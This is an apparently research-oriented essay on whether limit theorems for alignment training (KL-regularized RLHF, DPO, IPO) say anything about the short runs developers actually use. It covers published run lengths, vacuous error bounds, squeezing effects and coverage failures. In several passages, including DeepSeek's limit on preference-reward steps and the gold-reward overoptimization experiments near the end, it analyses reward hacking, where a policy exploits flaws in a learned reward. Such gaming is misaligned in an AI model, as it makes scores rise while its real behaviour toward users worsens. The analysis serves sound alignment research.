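# What asymptotic guarantees tell us about few-step alignment training

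## What the guarantees promise and how little training is run

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further to follow instructions, answer truthfully and decline harmful requests. Alignment training is the part of that second stage that is meant to make the model behave as people want. In most methods, the model repeatedly writes responses, a person or a program judges them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the better responses more likely.

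Many of these methods come with a theorem, usually about a limit: unlimited data, endless repetition of the cycle, or play between models that has settled into equilibrium. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls such a result an asymptotic guarantee: a proof that a process with enough resources, such as good human data, long training and a large network, produces a system that meets a stated specification. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser version, an argument that high performance during training implies approximate alignment. This version leaves more to show, because someone must still establish that performance in training was high.

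UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the institute's research agenda, argues that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as observation. That seems right, because tests on today's models may be weak evidence about a more capable successor, whereas a proof applies to any system that satisfies its premises. But one of those premises is that the system has been trained enough, and many runs stop after a few cycles.

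### Three clocks

"Enough training" can refer to the number of samples, gradient steps or rounds, which need not grow together. Samples are the labelled responses or comparisons used for training. A gradient step is one update of the weights on one batch of samples. A round is one cycle of sampling from the current model, labelling the samples and training on them, and it usually contains many gradient steps.

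A developer training on a fixed file of a million comparisons can take gradient steps for a month without completing a round, because the model in training never generates a new response. Another developer, who samples and labels new responses for every small batch, can run a thousand rounds with far fewer comparisons in total. Theorems tend to give a finite number for one of these counts (gradient steps, rounds or comparisons) while assuming that another has already gone to infinity.

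### The objective and its optimum

A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, so that a policy is a single number, the chance of A. Let the reference policy π_ref, the model from which training starts, choose each half the time, and let a trained policy choose A 90% of the time. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved:

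KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

In the example this is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

Judgements of quality usually enter through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

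If A scores one point higher than B, A wins 73% of their comparisons, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The model cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Training then seeks high scores without straying too far from the reference policy. It maximizes the KL-regularized objective

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the weight on staying close. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) cites a line of work on this objective going back to 2008. For its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), the company Meta set β to 0.01 or 0.005, depending on model size.

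The best policy has a closed form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this expression back into the objective gives, for each prompt, J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π\* is the unique maximizer. Any policy, including one whose training stopped early, therefore falls short of the maximum objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*.

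If the reference chooses A half the time and A has a one-point advantage, the optimum chooses A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1. If the reference writes A only 1% of the time, the optimum raises that to 2.7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. If the reference never writes A, the optimum never does either, at any positive β.

The formula assumes the score of A is known, but a training run has to encounter A before it can learn that A is good. Coverage is how well the training data include the responses that the best policy would give. The crudest measure divides how often the best policy writes a response by how often the data source does, and takes the largest such ratio over all responses. If the source writes A once in a hundred times and the best policy nearly always does, the ratio for A is about 100. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a less strict measure, the smallest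 constant C such that the squared error in the scores, averaged over the best policy's responses, is at most C times the same average over the data.

Realizability is the further assumption that the model class contains the exact policy described in the theorem. Suppose the target policy chooses A 73% of the time, but the class contains only two policies, one that chooses A 50% of the time and one that chooses it 90% of the time. Either policy is about 0.11 nats from the target, so training on more data cannot reduce the error below that.

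*Beyond RLHF* supplies a theorem that uses all of this. It posits a target policy π\* whose own log-probabilities, times a constant γ, play the role of the Bradley–Terry scores. Let π̂ be the policy in a finite class Π that best fits n independent comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant that depends on the range of the scores,

E[KL(π\* ‖ π̂)] ≤ (C/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

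The theorem holds for a finite number of comparisons, and doubling that number halves the bound. It effectively assumes infinitely many gradient steps, because π̂ is the exact best fit rather than the policy an optimizer has reached when it stops. The number of rounds doesn't affect the bound, since all the responses come from one fixed source.

When a method repeats training over several rounds, some theorems cover the last iterate, which is the final model, and others cover the average iterate, which picks one of the rounds' models at random for each response. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always learns to beat its own previous move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Its last iterate is a single move, which an opponent can always beat, while its average iterate plays each move a third of the time, so no opponent can expect to win more often than it loses.

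### How long the published runs are

Meta set the pattern of training in a few large rounds with its Llama models. For *Llama 2*, it trained five successive versions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to score responses from human comparisons and the policy is trained to score highly. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, which draws several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the one with the highest score. After that it added PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy update, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning on selected responses followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

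Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check runs much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for 10,400 gradient steps on mathematics, coding and logic problems. Each batch of 8,192 sampled outputs was used for sixteen gradient steps, so training took about 650 rounds of sampling.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, shows how far the number of gradient steps and the number of rounds can diverge within one pipeline. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the DPO stage made one pass over 150,000 pairs, with preferred responses from a larger outside model and rejected responses from a much smaller one. This stage took about 1,170 gradient steps and, strictly counted, included no rounds. The reinforcement learning that followed drew a fresh batch for each of its 1,400 steps.

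Other reports give the amount of training in stages. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second phase of reinforcement learning after an intermediate rejection-sampling step, and this iteration raised the average mathematics score from 60.37 to 62.24. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single stage for each of two released models.

Smaller projects from 2026 tend to give exact counts for their training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses repeated rejection sampling as a baseline. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trains an agent to work in a computer terminal. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) trains a planner for image generation, and *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trains one for robots. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning changes a base model. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) reports a training run on a network that anyone could join with their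 own hardware.

| Work | Length of the run | When the current model supplies samples |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | five versions; 200–400 PPO iterations of eight gradient steps each | for each version; in PPO, at every iteration |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | six rounds; for the largest models 8,500–9,000 fine-tuning steps, fewer in DPO | between rounds |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 10,400 gradient steps | every 16 steps, about 650 rounds |
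| *DeepSeek-R1*, second stage of R1 | 1,700 gradient steps | throughout |
| *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* | two reinforcement-learning phases | within and between phases |
| *Olmo 3*, DPO | one pass over 150,000–260,000 pairs | never, for the 7B reasoning model |
| *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning | 450, 750, 1,400 or 2,000 steps, by model | throughout |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | one stage per model | throughout |
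| *Beyond Reasoning*, baseline | at most 15 rounds, fewer after five without gain | every round |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | headline results at step 48 | throughout |
| *Look Back to Move Forward* | five rounds, 40 gradient steps | every round |
| *AgenticRoboRL* | nine rounds; 206 gradient steps in the first six | every round |
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 460 steps | every step |
| *Gumbel Substitution* | 158 gradient steps in 11 days | throughout |

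The table includes only developers who publish their counts, so it is a convenience sample. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the practical details of rejection sampling are poorly documented.

Still, the table shows that post-training can take more than a few steps. R1-Zero's 650 rounds are about a hundred times Llama 3's six. But the high counts come mostly from training on rewards that a program can verify, and counts are generally lower when the reward stands in for human preference. In the second stage of R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the responses do not improve. Those 400 steps are 25 rounds if that stage kept the sixteen-step cycle. *Olmo 3* is a partial exception, since its training mix included chat prompts scored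 by another language model throughout.

Long runs also make it less clear what counts as a round. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), sampling and training happen at the same time. About one training step in five used at least one attempt that had taken more than six hours, and the average token came from a policy five versions old. A single response can therefore mix the output of several policies. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) handles this by recording which version produced each token. *Limite 1B* (2026) keeps the boundary between rounds, but its data still go stale. The first run made 19 updates on average for each sampling policy, and the developers cut this to 9 in the second run to improve stability. Such systems do not exactly match a theorem that is indexed by rounds and assumes fresh samples at the start of each.

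A long run may not be near its limit either. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, training accuracy rose from 7% to 41% in 50 steps and levelled off between 50% and 54% after about 150. A much better policy that the run never sampled could still exist, even though the plateau looks like convergence.

Researchers have tried to estimate the limit by extrapolation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to pass rate against the logarithm of compute and reads off a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits similar curves to runs of a few hundred steps. For models trained on mathematics and tested on coding, the fitted ceiling was 100%, with the midpoint of the curve beyond a million GPU-hours. A straight line with no ceiling fitted nearly as well (R² of 0.845 against 0.881). A ceiling like this results from the choice of curve and cannot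 stand in for a proof about the limit.

### Four questions to put to a theorem

How much a limit theorem tells us about a short training run depends on whether its bound rules anything out after so few steps, whether its assumptions hold, whether it covers the policy developers keep, and whether the limit is desirable.

Many results about repeated play bound some gap by c/√T after T rounds. Some of these gaps can never exceed one, such as the duality gap, which measures distance from equilibrium in a preference game. For such a gap, the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, until T exceeds c². If c = 10, the bound is vacuous for the first 100 rounds.

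Sample bounds can be vacuous too. For a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, counting every possible setting of the weights gives ln|Π| of about 78 billion. With C and γ set to one and 260,000 comparisons, the largest preference set in *Olmo 3*, the theorem from *Beyond RLHF* gives a bound near 300,000 nats before the hidden constant. Picking every token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 already stays within about 190,000 nats of any target, even for responses of 16,384 tokens. Counting weight settings is the crudest way to size a model class, and a sharper measure would shrink the bound. But in this form, the bound doesn't help explain why preference training works.

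The coverage and realizability assumptions are hard to check on a real model. The assumption that each round of training converges is easier to doubt, and the common practice of resetting the reference policy depends on it. R1-Zero's developers replaced the reference policy with the current model every 400 steps. If each round reached its optimum, the first would end at π_ref exp(r/β), the second would multiply by exp(r/β) again, and the i-th would match a single run with weight β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that this equivalence holds if earlier rounds converged. It also reports that resets work better than a smaller β from the start, so the training path matters as well as the optimum.

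R1-Zero was trained with β = 0.001. At the optimum for that value, one point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, though the exponent is only indicative because the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of samples. A policy at that optimum would solve practically every problem that the reference ever solves. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is a very large gain, but the policy still looks some way short of its optimum, even allowing for the change from training problems to test problems.

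Developers often keep a policy that is neither the last iterate nor the average. *AgenticRoboRL* ran nine rounds and kept the model from round six, selected on separate validation tasks. Meta averaged the weights of Llama 3 models from different experiments at each stage, which is different from mixing the outputs of successive rounds. A theorem about the average iterate does not automatically apply to a selected checkpoint or a weight-averaged model.

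One way around this is to bound the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor at any stage. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take safety in the limit as a baseline and derive such a bound by grouping candidate predictors by how far their training loss still is from its target. Their bound needs two further assumptions, one about the training dynamics and one that dangerous predictors are rare at each level of loss. They argue for the second assumption but do not prove it.

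*Beyond RLHF* points out a dilemma in the large-data limit of the KL-regularized objective. As data accumulate, β should shrink so that the model can learn from them, but at β = 0 the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which is poor behavior for a language model. If β stays positive, the reference policy still constrains the model no matter how much data arrive.

Experiments show versions of the same problem well before training reaches any limit. *Olmo 3* found that DPO improved performance up to a point that varied by task, after which further tuning hurt. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending a run caused a sharp drop on a programming benchmark, and the developers had to reset both the reference policy and the optimizer. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model as it learned from its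 own outputs. Its average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 34.0 before training to 35.9 after 50 steps, then fell to 32.9 after 150 and 31.5 after 200, so a proof that the process converges would be a reason to stop training this model early.

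## Direct preference optimization on a fixed dataset

DPO trains on a fixed dataset of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Rafailov and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF. It replaces reinforcement learning with a single loss, much like the one used to train a classifier.

### From the optimum to the loss

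The derivation runs the closed form of the optimum backwards. If π\* is the best policy for a score r, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Now put any policy π in place of π\* and call the resulting difference the margin:

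u = β ( ln [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − ln [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The policy then implies a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) for the recorded preference, and the DPO loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

L(π) = average over pairs of ln(1 + exp(−u))

Training begins at the reference policy, where u is zero for every pair and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that raters choose y_w over y_l with probability p, and that the dataset contains unlimited comparisons of this pair. The expected loss is then lowest at u = ln [p / (1 − p)], which equals the true difference in scores under the Bradley–Terry model. If the dataset covers every response that the reference policy can generate, these differences determine the whole policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves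 that this is the same policy that RLHF would find with the true reward. This asymptotic guarantee for DPO assumes unlimited data, full coverage, Bradley–Terry preferences, an unrestricted policy class and an optimizer that reaches the minimum.

When the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, DPO and RLHF still agree on a policy as long as the best-fitting scores are finite, but that policy misrepresents the raters. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of each preference equal a difference in scores, so they add up to zero around any triangle of responses. The paper adds up the log-odds of the true preferences around each triangle and averages the squares of these sums. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 73% to 27%, the sum is 3. DPO then does best by giving all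 three responses the same score, for a loss of 0.69, while an unrestricted predictor would reach 0.58.

Preferences can fail the test even without a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If A actually beats C only 73% of the time, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 instead of 0. Wills and colleagues prove that, if preferences and scores are bounded, a nonzero average sets a lower bound on the loss that holds however large the network is.

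### One pair with one label

Preference datasets rarely reveal the true preference rate p. Most have a single rater for each pair or release only the majority's verdict, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. With one label, the observed rate is 100% whatever p is. The loss on that pair, ln(1 + exp(−u)), keeps falling as u grows, and for any positive β it reaches its lower limit only when the log-ratio is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty stops working when preferences look certain.

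Collecting a few more labels per pair doesn't help much. If people choose one response 80% of the time, three independent raters still agree unanimously in 52% of cases. Some datasets make the label certain by design. In the *Olmo 3* pairs for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the larger model's response was always labeled preferred, so even unlimited data from that recipe would imply no finite margin.

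Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy policy with three possible responses and one comparison per pair, which together ranked A first, B second and C third. They trained for 18,000 gradient steps and repeated each setting ten times. DPO moved all the probability to A at every β they tried. They suggest that RLHF avoids the worst of this because its reward model is underfitted in practice, which keeps the scores finite.

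A real DPO run stops long before the limit, and for a single pair one can work out how long the approach takes. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive how margins move under gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For one pair, the margin grows at a rate proportional to 1 / (1 + exp(u)). Choosing the unit of time so that the constant is 1 and starting from u = 0, the solution is

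u + exp(u) = 1 + t

The margin grows almost linearly at first and then only as the logarithm of time.

| Margin u | Preference rate it implies | Time to reach it | Change in log-ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.9 | 4.1 nats |
| 1.39 | 80% | 4.4 | 13.9 nats |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4 | 20 nats |
| 2.94 | 95% | 21 | 29 nats |
| 5 | 99.3% | 152 | 50 nats |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 100 nats |

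The policy therefore reaches the true preference rate during training and then overshoots it. If the true rate is 80%, the policy matches it at time 4.4 and is overconfident afterwards. Stopping early provides the regularization that β was supposed to provide, but no single stopping time suits every pair. A pair with a true rate of 60% is already overshooting at time 1, while one at 95% doesn't reach its true rate until about time 20.

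The number of gradient steps in each of these units depends on how strongly pairs affect each other. In Im and Li's equation, N pairs that all push the weights in the same direction each progress as fast as a single pair trained alone, while N pairs that don't affect each other each progress N times more slowly.

β does still matter in a run that stops, though in an unexpected way. The unit of time is proportional to 1/β², so under plain gradient descent a larger β makes the margin grow faster. Take a training length at which a pair with β = 0.1 has reached time 1. Its log-ratio has moved by 4.4 nats, and with β = 0.01 it would have moved by only 0.5. A hundred thousand times later the order has reversed, with about 115 nats at β = 0.1 and 690 at β = 0.01. A developer who raises β to keep a short run close to the reference could therefore get the opposite. The widely used Adam optimizer divides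 each step by the recent size of the gradients, which should remove most of the early effect.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which converges to a solution that is already regularized. It replaces the logistic curve with a squared error and gives the log-ratio a finite target, 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. In the toy problem, the policy trained with IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left testing on language models to later work.

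### Rankings and falling probabilities

A model trained to DPO's optimum should give chosen responses higher probability than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues measured how often models do this, which they call ranking accuracy, on up to 1,000 pairs from each of several common preference datasets. Most models tuned with DPO or RLHF ranked fewer than 60% of the pairs correctly.

They also worked out what a perfect optimizer would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers y_w, the optimum satisfies

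π\*(y_w|x) / π\*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

With α = 75% and β = 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The optimum therefore corrects the reference policy's ranking if it favours the rejected response by up to 11 nats, but doesn't correct larger errors. When raters are unanimous, it corrects errors of any size.

On the AlpacaFarm validation set, the four models compared ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly, while the median idealized accuracy over a range of β was 93–99%. Because longer responses have lower probability and the chosen response is often the longer one, Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation with log-probabilities divided by length. The models then ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly, and the idealized accuracy was 73–98%.

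This comparison is a rather loose test of the limit theorem. Llama 2 Chat and Gemma went through RLHF on their developers' own data, so the ideal figure is based on different raters from those whose preferences were used to train the models. But Chen and colleagues report that DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking even on its training pairs, and that the reference policy's probabilities largely determine which pairs end up ranked correctly.

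The time course above offers a simple explanation. If the reference favours the rejected response by 50 nats, training at β = 0.1 has to push the margin past 5 to reverse the order. This takes 152 units of time, whereas the margin reaches 2 after only 8 units, when the loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. Correcting an error of 100 nats takes 22,000 units. A stopped run can therefore have a low loss and still misrank most of the pairs that the reference misranked.

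A model with low ranking accuracy can still be good. The DPO loss rewards a model only for making the chosen response gain on the rejected one relative to the reference, which Wills and colleagues measure as contextual preference accuracy. They prove that this accuracy falls short of its best possible value by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's own output, rise together while the policy is near the reference but move in opposite directions once it is far away. This is another reason to stop training early, and a reason not to use ranking accuracy to decide when to stop.

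DPO can reduce its loss while making the chosen response less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −100, and training takes the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −130. At β = 0.1 the margin is 2 and the loss has fallen, but the model is now 22,000 times less likely to write the response that raters chose. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat a fall in both probabilities as a regular feature of DPO and RLHF. They argue that it can be desirable, because if the best response is missing from the dataset, probability has to move from the recorded responses to that one. This argument assumes good coverage and a model that generalizes correctly between responses. The paper also shows that when the model doesn't generalize this way, DPO can raise the probability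 of bad responses instead.

Ren and Sutherland's account of learning dynamics from 2024 traces where the probability goes. Their decomposition, restated in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), describes how one gradient step on a response y to prompt x changes the log-probabilities for another prompt x′:

change in ln π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

η is the learning rate. G is the push that the loss exerts on the scores of the possible next tokens, K measures how far the model's weights carry a change from x to x′, and A converts scores into log-probabilities.

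While two responses share the same opening, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one act on the same next-token distribution, so their side effects cancel. Once the responses diverge, their contexts differ and the side effects no longer cancel. For example, at some position in the rejected response, the model might give 90% to one token, 5% and 4% to two others, and 1% to the token that actually appears there. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores, pushing that last token down, lowers its probability to 0.2%. The 90% token rises to 96%, and the 5% token falls to 2.3%, although nothing in the data marked it as worse. If K is large between this context and the matching place in the chosen response, the chosen tokens lose probability in the same way.

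Researchers call this the squeezing effect, because the probability ends up on whatever the model already favoured. It is strongest when the rejected response was already very unlikely, which is common in a fixed dataset written by other models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links the effect to these easy negatives in vision-language models. The loss on such pairs is already small, but DPO's built-in damping often fails to suppress the push against the rejected response, and the remaining push is large and noisy. The paper attributes the problem to this unregulated push and suggests it could be fixed within preference optimization. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, with a per-token score that can identify harmful tokens before the update.

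### Responses the file does not cover

Squeezing moves probability toward responses to which the model already gave high probability. A fixed dataset also allows a worse outcome, which Song and colleagues show in an example with three possible responses. The reference policy generates only the first two, so the dataset never contains the third. Reducing the optimal policy's probabilities for the first two by the same factor changes neither their ratio nor the DPO loss, but the lost probability must go to the third response.

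The third response can receive a large share of the probability. If the policy's implied score for both covered responses is too low by only 0.1, then at β = 0.1 their combined probability shrinks by a factor of e, and the third response gets 63%. Since the reference assigns that response zero probability, the KL divergence from the trained policy to the reference is infinite, and so is the corresponding penalty in the RLHF objective.

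Song and colleagues show that DPO needs a stronger coverage condition than RLHF. DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy may produce any response more than C times as often as the reference does. RLHF needs this bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference, because it samples from the policy during training and can measure and penalize drift. IPO also needs global coverage, so its finite target does not remove the requirement.

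A language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so in practice the infinity becomes a large finite number. If the reference gives the third response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is ordinary for a paragraph of text, then C must be at least e¹⁰⁰, and moving 63% of the probability to that response produces a KL divergence from the reference of about 63 nats. The theorem shows only that the loss permits such a policy. A network trained from the reference for a thousand small steps may never get near it, and the proof gives no rate at which it would.

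Two remedies follow from the analysis. Song and colleagues keep the DPO loss on the fixed dataset and add fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy only to estimate the KL penalty. On a summarization task, this hybrid had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower KL divergence from the reference. It is also cheaper than iterative DPO, which labels new responses every round.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) offers the other remedy, which keeps the dataset and changes the penalty. It adds a chi-squared divergence to the usual KL penalty, equal to half the average of (z − 1)² under the reference, where z is the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). This replaces ln z in the DPO margin with z + ln z. To contribute 20 to the margin, ln z alone needs a ratio of about 485 million, whereas z + ln z needs about 17. The policy can thus fit the same preference while increasing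 the probability of responses that the reference rarely produces by much less. The guarantee then requires the data to cover only the policy that one hopes to match, instead of every policy in the class. The single-pair problem remains, because the loss still keeps falling as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero.

### Error bounds at real dataset sizes

Several groups have replaced the limit theorem with bounds for a finite number of comparisons n. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the reward lost compared with the best policy in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalization, a weighted sum of d_P features. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, the bound is on the order of √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

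DPO's bound shrinks faster with n, but with equal dimensions it is smaller than RLHF's only when n exceeds d/β². For β = 0.1 and 4,096 features, a typical width for the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, that threshold is about 410,000 comparisons, well above the 260,000 in the largest *Olmo 3* set. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have more dimensions than there are comparisons, in which case RLHF has the better bound. But if no weighted sum of features matches the true score, RLHF keeps a constant error, while DPO can reduce its error by lowering β as the data grow.

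They also bound the reward lost by stopping early. For DPO, the bound is on the order of (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t after t gradient steps. With the n = 150,000 pairs and t = 1,170 steps of the *Olmo 3* run, and again taking β = 0.1, it falls from 10 to 9.99. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed 1, and the bound would become useful only after several million steps. Real runs change the model's behaviour in far fewer steps, so the bound is much too loose for the part of training that matters here.

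Im and Li address short training directly. They consider prompts that fall into K pairs of clusters, one pair per concept, with Q training samples in each cluster and single-token answers such as "Yes" and "No". They stop the clock early, when every training margin is positive but none exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1. At that point, the share of new comparisons that the policy gets wrong is, with high probability, at most

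2KQ² exp(−Q^(1/4) / 6)

This is the right kind of theorem for a few-step run, but its bound is far too loose to be useful. With one concept and 500 samples per cluster, the bound is about 227,000, although the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. The bound grows with more data until Q reaches 5.3 million, and it falls below 1 only when Q reaches about 5.6 billion. Im and Li also give a tighter version.

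The equations cover only the last layer, but their qualitative prediction held in an experiment that fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B with DPO. The training statements expressed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, such as being risk-averse. Margins grew more slowly the more personas there were, both on training statements and on new ones.

The 1/n bound in *Beyond RLHF* applies to a loss similar to DPO's that leaves the reference policy out of the margin. The theorem also sets the separate KL penalty to zero. With the coverage constant and γ both set to 1, the bound falls to one nat with 260,000 comparisons only if the model has fewer than about 23,000 adjustable 16-bit weights. The framework also covers a variant of RLHF with an added entropy term. The guarantee for that variant is better than for the DPO-like loss, which matches the common finding that training on the policy's own samples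 works better.

Wills and colleagues split DPO's excess loss into terms for the network's limited capacity, departures from the Bradley–Terry model, the complexity of the model class, and sampling noise. They clip the scores to a fixed range because, without clipping, minimizing the loss on a single label would require an infinite log-ratio.

| Bound | What it limits | Value at 260,000 comparisons | Level at which it is vacuous |
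|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues, RLHF | reward lost | 0.13 for 4,096 features; at least 4 with the coverage factor | 1 |
| Nika and colleagues, DPO at β = 0.1 | reward lost | 0.16 for 4,096 features; at least 5 with the coverage factor | 1 |
| Im and Li, one concept | share of new pairs misjudged | 1.4 billion | 1 |
| *Beyond RLHF* | KL divergence from the target policy | about 300,000 nats for 7 billion weights | about 190,000 nats for long responses |
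| Wills and colleagues, noise term alone | contextual preference accuracy lost | 0.15 with scores clipped to ±1 | 0.5 |

Nika and colleagues' coverage factor grows when the data cover some direction in feature space poorly. Their features have length at most 1, so comparisons spread over 4,096 directions must cover at least one of them thinly. The factor is therefore at least 32 unless one adds a strong regularizer, which introduces its own error term. Wills and colleagues' noise term is the only entry that stays informative, and it is only one part of their bound. The complexity term can be as large as 8 for a network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, while a policy that never leaves the reference has an excess loss of at most 0.69.

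So none of these bounds is informative for a full-sized model trained on a real preference set. They are useful for comparing methods, such as showing which one suffers more from missing coverage or from too many dimensions. A developer can get a more informative number by holding out 1,000 comparisons. With 95% confidence, the accuracy measured on them is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy, regardless of the model's size or when training stopped. This guarantee applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, which contain no example of the third response in Song and colleagues' construction.

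## Optimizing against a learned reward model

RLHF moves the policy away from the responses used to train the reward model, so the model's errors on unfamiliar responses matter more than they would on a fixed test set. The closed form for the KL-regularized optimum holds for any score, so an optimizer run to convergence on a learned reward r̂ would reach the optimum for r̂. This guarantee doesn't extend to the true score r, on which the resulting policy can still do terribly.

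Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the reference policy exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reward model scores this response 3 points above ordinary responses, but raters would score it 5 points below them. The optimal policy produces this response 0.2% of the time at β = 1, 69% of the time at β = 0.3, and almost always at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a run that stops while the response is still rare produces a better policy than one that converges.

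### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring this damage requires the true reward, but human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

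They used two optimizers. One was PPO with the KL penalty set to zero. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Under both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

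reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β here already stands for the KL weight.) Larger proxies had a smaller b, and for reinforcement learning the value of a hardly depended on proxy size.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't describe the very start of training.

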